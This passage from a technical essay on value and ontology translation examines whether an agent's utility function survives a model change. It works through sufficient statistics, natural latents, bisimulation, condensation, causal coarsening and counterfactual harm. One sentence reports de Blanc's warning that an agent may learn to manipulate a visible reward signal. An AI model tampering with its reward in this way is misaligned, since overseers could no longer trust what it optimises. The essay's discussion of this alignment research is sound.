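The practical claim also concerns the worst case. Wentworth and Lorell show that only natural latents are guaranteed to translate "absent further constraints" on Bob. Bob's model might include the coin anyway, or the agents might have observables beyond the ones they agree on, one of which could reveal it. If Alice knows that Bob built his model by extending hers, she may be able to translate far more than the theorem guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents, though the agents still have to work out which words refer to which.

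The two claims lead to different actions. Suppose an agent values heads at 1 and tails at 0, and thinks the coin in the sealed box is equally likely to show either. Whether it waits or turns the box, its expected utility is 0.5. A window in the box would let it see the coin and turn the box whenever the coin showed tails, raising its expected utility to 1. A designer who accepts the semantic claim has already given both faces the same utility, so the window would not benefit the redesigned agent. A designer who accepts only the practical claim keeps a record of the original utility function, and would give up to 0.5 units of utility to have the window fitted.

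## Choosing what the statistic must predict

Adding a window to the sealed box puts heads and tails in different causal states, because the agent's later observations now depend on which face is up. The coin is unchanged, but the statistic has more to predict. A minimal sufficient statistic is minimal for a particular prediction target, so someone has to choose the target before the uniqueness theorems apply.

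Suppose the data are two fair, independent bits, A and B, and the agent's utility equals B. The exclusive-or A ⊕ B is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

| Prediction target | Minimal sufficient statistic | Values of (A, B) that it merges | Utility survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | no |
| A ⊕ B | A ⊕ B | 00 with 11, and 01 with 10 | no |
| (A, B) | (A, B) | none | yes |

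All three statistics are unique up to relabelling, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one of them. Neither A nor A ⊕ B alone gives any information about B, although together they determine it. If Alice has to predict A and Bob has to predict A ⊕ B, each gets a canonical statistic, but the utility function can't be written as a function of either one, and neither can be translated into the other.

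Two targets can be ranked when the smaller is a function of the larger. Any statistic that is sufficient for the larger target is then also sufficient for the smaller. The minimal statistic for the smaller target is therefore a function of the minimal statistic for the larger, so enlarging a target can split classes but not merge them. A and A ⊕ B can't be ranked this way because neither is a function of the other.

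### Any loss function, once the target is fixed

*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) cites a theorem by the statisticians Blackwell and Girshick that seems to make the choice of target less important. According to the theorem, you can carry out the optimal strategy under any loss function knowing only a sufficient statistic, so you can decide what to remember without knowing what the forecast is for. This applies to utility functions too, because a loss function measures how bad each action is in each outcome, which is utility with the sign reversed.

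The proof shows how far this goes. Let x be the data, Y the target, η a sufficient statistic and L(a, Y) the loss from action a. Then

E[L(a, Y) | x] = Σ<sub>y</sub> L(a, y) P(y | x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> L(a, y) P(y | η(x)).

The second step uses sufficiency. The data now enter only through η(x), so an agent that knows η(x) can find the best action. This assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the target. If it also depends on some other fact Z, the agent needs P(y, z | x), which η(x) may not determine. In the two-bit example, an agent that remembers only A can bet on A as well as one that remembers both bits. But it wins only half its bets on B, while an agent with the full data always wins.

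The theorem still applies when the loss depends on a further fact, provided the target screens that fact off from the data. Suppose a picnic organiser has a barometer reading and cares whether her guests get wet. If their chance of getting wet depends only on whether it rains, she needs only a statistic that is sufficient for rain. The theorem does not cover the sealed room, because the agent's future observations do not screen the occupant's welfare off from whether the agent pressed the button. It also does not cover a loss that depends on the data themselves, such as the daughter's loss from breaking her promise to her dying father.

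### From the next observation to the microstate

The effect of widening the target is easiest to see by comparing pairs of situations. Suppose a parent takes a child's temperature every morning and cares about the child's health and about the occupant of the sealed room. The table shows which targets distinguish the two situations in each pair.

| Two situations that differ in | Next reading | All future readings | Full microstate | Readings and reward |
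|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the child caught chickenpox yesterday | merged | separate | separate | separate |
| whether the occupant is well | merged | merged | separate | separate |
| the arrangement of the air molecules, with no effect on any reading | merged | merged | separate | merged |

*The next reading.* Chickenpox takes more than a week to cause a fever, so tomorrow's reading will be the same whether or not the child caught it. A statistic that predicts only tomorrow's reading can ignore the infection, but then the parent cannot predict the fever the day before it starts. If the parent must also be able to update the statistic using only its current value and the next reading, it has to record whether the child is infected. As with the Even process, a statistic that predicts the next reading and can be updated this way is sufficient for predicting the entire future. This is relevant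 to neural networks trained only to predict the next token.

Causal states predict all future readings, and this target still merges the occupant's two conditions. *Prediction Processes* describes the loss physically, for an observer who sees only a coarse function of a system's microstate (its complete physical description). The causal states divide the microstates into cells. Pushing the system from one cell to another changes the probabilities of what the observer will see. Changing the microstate inside a cell "might still make a difference, but to something else", which could include the occupant's welfare.

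If the statistic must predict the full microstate, the minimal statistic is the microstate itself, because each microstate gives probability 1 to itself and so no two make the same prediction. Every utility function on microstates then passes the constancy test. But the statistic discards no information, so the agent still has to match the microstates of one model with those of another, which was de Blanc's original problem.

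*Readings and reward.* This target gives the answer the parent requires in every row, keeping the infection and the occupant and leaving out the molecules.

### Predicting the reward as well

Researchers in reinforcement learning often include the reward in what a representation must predict. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) compresses an agent's history into a smaller set of states but leaves the rewards untouched, because an agent that maximises reward always needs them.

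Leaving out rewards causes trouble even in ordinary problems. A predictive state representation describes a system by the probabilities of future observations under each course of action, much like causal states that treat actions as inputs. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) derives a condition for such a representation to model rewards accurately, and finds that a non-trivial number of problems in a well-known public collection do not meet this condition. It proposes a version that predicts both observations and rewards.

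*Bisimulation* fixes the same problem when the model's states are known. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. You can find the classes by grouping states with the same rewards, then splitting any group whose members have different probabilities of moving to the other groups, and repeating until nothing changes. Suppose the parent's reward is 1 on a day when the child is well and 0 on a day of fever. The first round of splitting separates the state one day before the fever from the other healthy states, the second separates the state two days before, and so on back to the day of infection. In the sealed room, the occupant's two conditions have rewards of 10 and 0, so they start in different groups and stay in different groups. The agent therefore still chooses to press the button,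 even though no observation distinguishes the two conditions.

An *information state* applies the idea to an agent that sees only part of the environment. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives two definitions. In both, an information state is a function of the history that is sufficient to compute the expected reward. The first definition also requires it to be sufficient to predict its own next value. The second instead requires that it be sufficient to predict the next observation and that the agent can update it step by step. Either kind is enough for planning.

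An approximate information state meets these conditions with small errors, which limit how much a plan can lose. For example, if the expected reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, everything else is exact, and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the estimated total for any fixed policy is wrong by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the error is 1. If the representation merges the occupant's two conditions, it must be wrong by at least 5 about one of them, and the bound rises to 50. Errors of this kind can therefore be small only if the merged states have nearly equal rewards.

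*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that a representation that has to predict only its own next value can be a constant, which predicts itself perfectly but contains no information. Requiring it to predict the reward as well rules out a constant, unless the expected reward never varies.

They also prove that a designer can leave out explicit reward prediction if the representation preserves the value of each action. This value is the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes the action and then acts optimally. Subtracting γ times the expected value of the best next action from the action's value gives the reward. If both values are 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 9 = 1. A designer who uses action values instead of rewards therefore still needs a utility function, because the values encode it.

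### Models that are equal for a purpose

A target can also ignore observations that make no difference to reward. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes representations that only have to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. Two mazes that differ only in wall colour can then have the same representation.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the designer finer control over the target. A model here consists of rewards and transition probabilities. A policy determines how the agent acts, and a function v assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman update* of v is the expected reward for one step plus γ times the expected value of v in the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions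 if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the environment's state is a pair of bits (A, B), both of which can change over time, and every function in the set depends only on A. Then a model with the right rewards that predicts A correctly is equivalent to the true model, even if it gets B completely wrong. Adding a function that depends on B can distinguish the two models.

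Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as the designer adds policies and functions, until only the perfect model is left. They also show that with s states, k actions, m sufficiently different policies and n linearly independent functions, the set of remaining transition models has at most s(sk − mn) dimensions. For the four states of (A, B), two actions and two policies that always act differently, the bound is 24 dimensions for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four.

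This approach is useful for an agent with limited memory. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the agent can learn a model that ignores whatever is unrelated to its task. Grimm and colleagues also show that choosing the model that makes the observed transitions most likely can miss an available value-equivalent model. If an agent with a small model tries to predict everything, it may use its capacity on things that nobody values.

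### The dilemma

A statistic that predicts only a narrow target loses information the utility function depends on, but if the target includes everything, requiring the statistic to be minimal has no effect. Adding the reward to a narrow target avoids both problems in the old model, where the utility function assigns a reward to every state. De Blanc points out that the original goal may not be defined in the new model, and in that case the agent has no rewards from which to start grouping states.

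The coin in the sealed box shows the circularity. In the old model, heads has reward 1 and tails has reward 0, so bisimulation keeps two classes. In the new model, the magnetised disc has its north or south face up. If the agent gives a reward of 1 to only one face, bisimulation produces two classes that match the old ones perfectly, whichever face it chooses. If it rewards neither face, the two classes merge. To get the right classes, the agent must already know which face deserves the reward, which is the translation it was looking for.

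The circularity disappears if the reward is an observable that both models predict, as ordinary reinforcement learning often assumes. But that assumption can fail, which motivates Mohammedalamen and Bowling's study of agents. De Blanc also warned that an agent may learn to manipulate a visible reward signal.

Including the reward still reduces the work. Bisimulation in the old model can show that the parent needs counterparts for the infection and the occupant's welfare, and doesn't need them for the positions of a trillion molecules. It cannot find those counterparts in the new model.

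### Fixing one model in advance

Kosoy's instrumental rewards avoid the circularity, but they exclude the coin and the occupant. A separate question is how to start from a reward function defined in only one model.

An agent can keep its old model permanently as a core and consider only hypotheses that refine it. A hypothesis refines the core if each of its states belongs to exactly one core state. Let π be the map from the hypothesis's states to the core's. If U is the utility function on the core, U∘π is the utility function on the hypothesis. The agent never has to search for a translation, because each hypothesis comes with its own map π.

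Under this rule, the magnetised disc gives two hypotheses, one in which the north face is heads and one in which the south face is heads, so the choice between the two maps becomes ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.8, and thinks under both that north is up with probability 0.9. Then heads is up with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the agent should leave the box alone. If someone fits a window, the agent can learn which hypothesis is right. Without a window, a second agent that gave the first hypothesis a probability of 0.2 would turn the box over, and no evidence could bring the two to agree. The core makes the question of which face is heads meaningful within the model, but the answer depends on the agent's prior.

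The rule works well when a new theory adds detail beneath the old concepts. A physicist who learns that gases consist of molecules can still assign a temperature to each arrangement of molecules in a container. The rule works badly for the physician who wanted to balance his patients' humours, because bacteriology doesn't refine his core. He can reject bacteriology and treat infections badly, or add four undetectable humours to it and keep trying to balance them. A fixed core therefore preserves the utility function because it rules out the kind of change that made translation difficult.

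### Dividing the world into observables

The definition of a natural latent mentions only a latent and two observables, not a target, but someone still has to choose the observables. As with the cameras in the house, that choice affects which values survive. Suppose four sensors read the two fair bits, with sensors 1 and 2 both showing A and sensors 3 and 4 both showing B. The rows of the table differ only in how the sensors are grouped.

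| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent | A utility equal to B survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensors 1 and 3 | sensors 2 and 4 | (A, B) | yes |
| sensors 1 and 2 | sensors 3 and 4 | a constant | no |
| sensor 1 | sensors 2, 3 and 4 | A | no |
| sensor 3 | sensors 1, 2 and 4 | B | yes |

Each latent mediates exactly and can be recovered exactly from both sides. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds in every row, so it can't be used to choose between rows.

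*Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, is less sensitive to the grouping because it can handle any number of observables at once. An introductory post, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is needed for. A clerk has to fetch every notebook whose tags include any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a third notebook with both tags, so that a visitor who asks about both subjects doesn't need two copies.

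In the probabilistic version, the questions are *given variables*, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the amount of text. The clerk can use a notebook with more tags to decode one with fewer, so we count only the information each latent adds. A condensation is *perfect* if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as many bits as the answers contain.

In the example of the house with two cameras, the theory retains the stove. The light and the stove are each on half the time, and the gate is open half the time, all independently. The light is recorded in a notebook tagged with both pictures, the stove in one tagged with the kitchen picture, and the gate in one tagged with the garden picture.

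| Question | Latents fetched | Bits fetched | Bits in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the kitchen camera show? | light, stove | 2 | 2 |
| What does the garden camera show? | light, gate | 2 | 2 |
| What do both show? | light, stove, gate | 3 | 3 |

The condensation is perfect, and a fact recorded in only one place has its own latent. Natural latents leave such facts out. Repeated flips of a biased coin work the same way. *Condensation and relevance* explains that the shared latent is the bias, which captures only what the flips have in common. The remaining information about each flip goes into a latent for that flip.

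Eisenstat also proves that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same given variables approximately correspond. *Research directions in condensation* calls this uniqueness result the objectivity theorem. *A summary of condensation* therefore presents the theory as an account of when different agents should arrive at the same concepts.

The correspondence may involve several latents at once. Bob could replace the stove's notebook with one that records whether the stove and the light are in the same state. His condensation is also perfect, but Alice can't learn anything about the stove from his new latent alone. She has to combine it with the light's state, so her utility function translates to the pair of latents rather than to a single one.

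Condensation manages this because it reorganises the given variables without discarding any of their content. It is a complete target relative to those variables, and any utility function that depends only on them passes the constancy test. A perfect condensation adds no hidden facts beyond those needed to reconstruct the given variables, so if these are the sensor's readings, it leaves out the coin in the sealed box. Given variables don't have to be observable, so Alice could add the coin's face to her list. But the theorem compares condensations of the same list, so Bob would need the coin's face on his list too, and they would have to know that they meant the same face.

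The list also affects whether a perfect condensation exists at all. With A and B as the only questions, two notebooks are perfect. Add A ⊕ B as a third question, and no perfect condensation is possible:

1. Any two of the answers contain two bits, and so do all three. A notebook tagged with only one question must therefore be empty, or asking that question as well as the other two would cost extra.
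2. All the text is then in notebooks with at least two tags, and it comes to two bits.
3. The clerk fetches each of these notebooks for at least two of the three single questions, so the costs of the single questions add up to at least four bits.
4. Each answer contains only one bit, so the costs should add up to three.

The third question adds no information, since A and B already determine its answer, but the theorem no longer applies to the example once that question is included. *Condensation* observes that "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them", and Alice and Bob have to share that frame before we can use the theorem to compare their concepts. The post also warns that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so an agent with limited time might organise its knowledge differently.

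### Values in the division of possibilities

If the target has to reflect what the agent values, a translator could look for clues in how the agent already divides up the world. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that these divisions are part of what people value, so a list of explicit goals is incomplete without them.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. She no longer thinks or feels that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch. The question divides her options in a way that comes from values she has given up.

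An opponent could reply that such divisions only reflect an agent's goals. Imagine three robots in the same hedge maze. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height, one looks for the exit and could manage with a floor plan, and one clears obstacles and needs to represent their weight. A designer can choose for each robot the representation that maximizes the expected utility of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the resources needed to use it. The representation then follows from the reward and adds nothing to it, as in value equivalence.

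Aronowitz accepts this for the robots but not for people, whose divisions have other sources. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos tended to mark the start of a new event when a moving figure changed direction, while German speakers did not. The difference matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Other divisions, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, are common to nearly everyone, and some, like Masha's, come from a person's own past. Updating all of them whenever a goal changed would be slow and risky, so old values can persist in them. We therefore can't work out how someone divides the possibilities from their current goals alone, and the divisions affect what they do.

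Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. Masha could resolve the conflict by dropping the old division between meals that mix meat and dairy and meals that don't, or by starting to care about it again. On the usual view, only dropping it would correct a mistake. A translator who builds the target from Masha's explicit utility function would merge meals that differ only in this way. On Aronowitz's account, the translator would then be resolving the conflict for Masha by dropping the division.

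Keeping every division would be a poor alternative, because the target would then include distinctions of grammar. A French speaker's habit of starting a new event at each turn, for example, probably has little to do with what she wants. The divisions are evidence about a person's values, but someone still has to judge which ones matter.

Aronowitz states that the argument applies to agents with limited computing power, not to ideal ones. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for example, an action is equally desirable however you divide the possibilities. Wentworth's ideal agent would have no values of this kind to lose, because its reasoning is unlimited. The people it is supposed to represent might have such values, and two of them could need different prediction targets even if they shared every observation and every stated goal.

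## Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Two models can assign the same probability to every observation and still predict different effects of an action. Suppose a carer records whether each of a woman's visitors brought a gift (X = 1) and whether the woman was joyful that day (Y = 1). Visits are independent, half of the visitors bring gifts, she is joyful on half of the days, and X equals Y with probability 0.8. The gifts may make her joyful, or visitors may bring gifts when she sounds joyful on the phone.

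The two explanations differ in their interventional distributions, which give the probabilities when someone sets a variable from outside. Here do(X = 1) means that a visitor brings a gift regardless of how the woman sounded on the phone.

| Model | Joyful, given that a visitor brought a gift | Joyful after do(X = 1) | Joyful after do(X = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts cause joy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
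| Joy causes gifts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a new visitor values the woman's joy at 1 and counts the cost of a gift as 0.2. If gifts cause joy, bringing one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and coming empty-handed is worth 0.2. If joy causes gifts, bringing one is worth 0.3 and coming empty-handed is worth 0.5. The log has the same probabilities in both cases. It also has a single causal state in both, because past visits don't help to predict later ones. Those probabilities, and anything computed from them alone, are therefore not enough to determine whether the visitor should bring a gift.

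The visitor may also value the causal link itself. Someone who wants her gifts to cheer her friend would be disappointed to learn that they never did, even if the friend had just as many joyful days. In his thesis, Chalupka notes that computational mechanics uses only conditional probabilities, which summarise phenomena but do not support causal reasoning.

A designer can bring causes into the reduction by requiring predictions for every action the agent might take, which tends to split classes. The designer can also keep the same variable but ask what happens when someone sets it, instead of what it predicts when someone observes it. This usually merges classes.

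### Predictions for every course of action

Suppose a lamp is off and nobody will ever press its switch. In one history the agent heard the fuse blow, and in another it didn't. A passive observer predicts darkness after both, so it puts both histories in the same causal state. A predictor that must also predict what would happen if the agent pressed the switch has to put them in different states.

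Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend causal states to channels that turn one sequence into another. If the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations, two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The resulting model is the ε-transducer. Its states are the causal states that treat actions as inputs.

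Predictive state representations store similar information in the form of probabilities of *tests*. A test pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations, and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. For the lamp, the test "press, then see light" has probability 0 after the fuse blows and 1 otherwise. If an environment has n hidden states, the probability of any test is a weighted sum of the probabilities of at most n well-chosen tests. Tests also cover plans that react to events, because the chance of a particular run under such a plan is the probability of the test made up of that run's observations and the actions the plan would choose along the way.

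Shalizi and Shalizi credit predictive state representations to Littman, Sutton and Singh, and note that these representations are not generally minimal. A designer who wanted a canonical target would therefore have to group histories that give every test the same probability.

Treating actions as inputs can also merge histories. Suppose the fuse is intact and the agent presses the switch tomorrow only if it saw a red card today. A passive observer must remember the card to predict whether the lamp will light. An ε-transducer does not need to record the card, because it takes the agent's action as an input and the card affects nothing else.

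| Two histories that differ in | Passive observer | Predictor for every action sequence |
|---|---|---|
| whether the fuse blew, if nobody will press the switch | merged | separate |
| whether the agent saw the red card | separate | merged |
| whether the agent helped the occupant of the sealed room | merged | merged |

Keeping the fuse is an improvement for a utility function, because an agent needs to know what each of its options would do, including those it won't choose. But the larger target makes agreement harder. If nobody has ever pressed the switch, Ana and Bo can share all their data and still disagree about what pressing it would do. They would then have different classes, or the same classes with different forecasts.

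The inputs must also be real interventions. A programmer could label the gifts in the carer's log as actions and the woman's mood as the observation, but conditioning on a gift would still give a probability of 0.8 in both models. The log would show the effect of a gift if the visitors had decided by tossing a coin, but when they decide after a phone call, it doesn't separate cause from effect.

### Setting the variable that was observed

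In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) compare the classes obtained by observing a variable with those obtained by setting it. In their main example, an image contains a vertical bar when a hidden fair coin H₁ is 1, and a horizontal bar when a second hidden fair coin H₂ is 1. Someone who sees the image may then perform a behaviour T. Both H₁ and the horizontal bar make T more likely, while the vertical bar has no effect on it.

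Let i be an image and h the values of the hidden variables. The probabilities of T after observing i and after replacing whatever image was there with i are

observing: Σ<sub>h</sub> P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

setting: Σ<sub>h</sub> P(T | i, h) P(h).

An image is evidence about the hidden coins when it is observed, but not when an experimenter sets it. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* gives numbers for the example, restated here as the probability that the behaviour occurs.

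| Image contains | After observing it | After setting it |
|---|---|---|
| both bars | 1 | 0.83 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |

The images fall into four classes under observation but only two under intervention. The vertical bar predicts the behaviour only because both depend on H₁, so drawing a vertical bar on the image does not change the behaviour.

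The causal coarsening theorem says that this pattern is typical. In the corrected version in Chalupka's thesis, I, T and H are discrete variables. H is a common cause of I and T, I also causes T, and there is no feedback from T to I or H. The theorem fixes two partitions of the images. The *causal partition* groups images that have the same effect on T when someone sets them. The *confounding partition* groups images i that have the same probability P(i | h) for every value h of H. Among all distributions with these two partitions, those in which observation merges images that intervention separates have measure zero. That means they take up no volume in the space of distributions, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. (The original version fixed the observational partition instead.)

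Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by sorting them into finitely many bins. They add that the causal partition may be trivial, because it merges no states if each has a different effect.

Exceptions to the theorem require an exact cancellation. Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of a disease, including three quarters of those who take a drug and one quarter of those who don't.

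| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recovery in the records | Recovery if everyone did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Go without | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the records, patients recover equally often with and without the drug, so a minimal predictive state merges the two cases, although the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2. Changing any one of the numbers slightly would break the tie. Such exact ties have measure zero, but they aren't necessarily rare in practice, because people build systems that produce them. A good thermostat turns up the heating exactly enough to offset cold weather, so the heating's output affects the room's temperature but doesn't predict it.

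When the theorem applies, replacing observation with intervention can only lose information that a utility function might need. Suppose an agent's utility is the value of H₁. The four observational classes preserve this utility because the vertical bar shows whether H₁ is 1. The two causal classes do not preserve it, and the best approximation using them is 0.5 everywhere. A measles infection is a hidden cause like H₁. Seeing a rash on a child is evidence of infection, but painting a rash on a healthy child does not infect her.

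Chalupka and colleagues show how to keep both kinds of information by adding a second variable, the *spurious correlate*, which separates the observational classes inside each causal class. In the example, it records the vertical bar. Together, the cause and the spurious correlate form the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting T, and separating them identifies the part that an agent can use to change T.

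### Using causal classes

The theorem lets an agent test one image from each observational class and apply the result to the rest of the class, instead of testing every image. In a simulation of the two bars, Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network this way and used it to alter images to change the behaviour. At first, nearly 40% of the alterations failed. After twenty rounds of testing altered images and adding the results to the training data, about 6% failed. A translated utility function could fail in the same way once an agent starts to optimise it.

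Causal classes also show when a goal is too coarse to act on. Eberhardt's example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. The effect of raising total cholesterol by ten points therefore depends on which component changes. If a patient's utility function refers only to the total, interventions with opposite effects on her risk of heart disease can satisfy the same goal. Eberhardt's rule is to merge states that have the same causal effect, but not states whose merger would make a manipulation ambiguous in this way.

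Which states have the same effect depends on which effects we choose to measure. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) constructs both causes and effects from detailed measurements, so we don't have to specify a high-level effect such as T in advance, but we must still choose what to measure. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) argues that the method sometimes merges states that an agent has practical reasons to keep apart, and sometimes separates states when the agent has no practical reason to. For example, it puts two drugs with the same recovery rate in one class even if one of them causes pain that nobody measured, and it separates drugs with recovery rates of 80% and 80.1% even if the difference would never affect a patient's decision.

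### Drugs with the same results and different victims

Interventional distributions describe how a population responds to each action. They don't determine what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which is a counterfactual question. An example is a pair of drugs for a disease from which half of patients recover without treatment.

| | Inert drug | Mixed drug |
|---|---|---|
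| Recover with or without it | 50% | 0% |
| Recover only with it | 0% | 50% |
| Recover only without it | 0% | 50% |
| Recover in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| *Recovery rate in the treated group* | 50% | 50% |
| *Recovery rate in the untreated group* | 50% | 50% |

Randomised trials of the two drugs would give the same results, however many patients took part. Yet the inert drug affects nobody, while the mixed drug saves half the patients and harms the other half. A reduction to interventional distributions puts both drugs in the same class, so no utility function defined on the classes can rank one drug above the other.

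Many people would rank them differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the patient's utility and U* is the utility under the default, then

harm = E[max(0, U* − U)] and benefit = E[max(0, U − U*)].

The maximum stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have recovered without it. This probability is 0 for the inert drug and 0.5 for the mixed one.

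Richens and colleagues give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Harm | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals benefit minus harm. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected recovery is indifferent between them, but they say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To represent this preference, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures harm aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

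With λ = 1, the doctor would also prefer a harmless treatment with a 75% recovery rate to treatment 2, although five more patients in every hundred would die. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would choose treatment 2. A translator still has to preserve the doctor's utility function, even if the translator would have chosen a different one. The translator also has to preserve the default against which harm is measured, since harm relative to a placebo can differ from harm relative to standard care.

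The visitor who wants to cheer her friend may also have a counterfactual preference, about whether her friend would have been joyful without the gift. Suppose experiments have confirmed that a gift raises the probability of joy from 0.2 to 0.8, and that she brings a gift and her friend is joyful. Two models can give the same predictions for every experiment with gifts but different probabilities that this gift made the difference. In one model, 60% of days are joyful only with a gift, 20% are joyful regardless and 20% are never joyful, so the gift made the difference with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In the other, 80% of days are joyful only with a gift and 20% only without one, so the gift certainly made the difference.

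### What experiments leave open

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal theory, arranged these questions in a hierarchy, from observation at the bottom, through intervention, to counterfactuals at the top. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) prove that, for all causal models except a set of measure zero, the complete answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the level above.

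This is compatible with the causal coarsening theorem, which also holds for almost all distributions. An agent can use the theorem to identify images that it can expect to have the same effect, but not to learn what that effect is. In the example of the two bars, the agent still has to run an experiment for each of the four classes to learn the probabilities 0.83 and 0.17.

The hierarchy theorem does not make every counterfactual unknowable. Let p₁ be the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it. A trial then gives limits on the expected harm:

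max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

For the inert and mixed drugs, the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.5. For the two treatments that Richens and colleagues consider, it is between 0 and 0.2. If every treated patient recovers, the harm must be zero.

Observing what people choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Suppose patients can sense whether the mixed drug would help them, and take it only if it would. All of them recover. In a trial that assigns the drug at random, only half of each group recovers. Half of the untreated group would have declined the drug anyway, and the observational records show that such patients recover without it. They account for all the recoveries in that group, so the patients who would have chosen the drug must die without it. The same reasoning shows that those who would have declined the drug die if they take it. Observation and experiment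 together therefore establish a harm of 0.5, which the trial alone could not. An agent that replaced observation with intervention would lose this evidence.

Assumptions about the causal mechanism can also help in estimating counterfactual harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give a human expert a set of possible answers. Such a system can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, one can estimate or bound the average harm from observational data. Richens and colleagues report that their method finds drug doses that are significantly less harmful than standard ones and equally effective. A trial alone can only bound the harm, so their estimates also depend on the form of the dose-response model they fit to the trial data.

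A designer could widen the prediction target to include what would happen to each patient with and without the drug. This would put the inert drug and the mixed drug in different classes, and a harm-averse utility function would pass the constancy test. But Ana and Bo could agree about every trial and still place a drug in different classes. More detailed variables sometimes resolve the disagreement. If a gene determines who benefits from the mixed drug, a trial that records the gene will find recovery rates of 100% and 0% in the two genetic groups, and the counterfactual becomes an ordinary prediction. If recovery depends on pure chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a particular patient, and a harm-averse doctor would have to decide what her preference refers to.

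### Direction in natural latents and factored spaces

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem makes no assumption about causal direction, and several causal structures satisfy its mediation condition. Suppose the observables are a letter and the reply, and the latent is the language both are written in. An editor may have chosen the language for both writers, or the second writer may have copied the language of the first. The language is a natural latent in either case.

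The difference appears when someone intervenes. If a translator puts the first letter into French before it is sent, the reply stays in its original language under the editor's rule, but changes to French if the second writer copies the first. Alice and Bob can therefore match their latents perfectly and still disagree about how to get a reply in French, because the theorem guarantees only that they mean the same thing by "French".

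Factored space models, which Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, add an ordering of variables. Every variable in such a model is a function of independent factors. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Two variables whose histories share no factors are independent, whatever the probabilities of the factors.

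The visitors' log shows how this can reveal a direction. Let N be 1 when X and Y differ, which happens with probability 0.2. If the independent factors are X and N, the gift has history {X} and joy has history {X, N}, so the gift comes before the joy. If the factors are Y and N, the order is reversed. Both choices fit the distribution when X and Y are fair.

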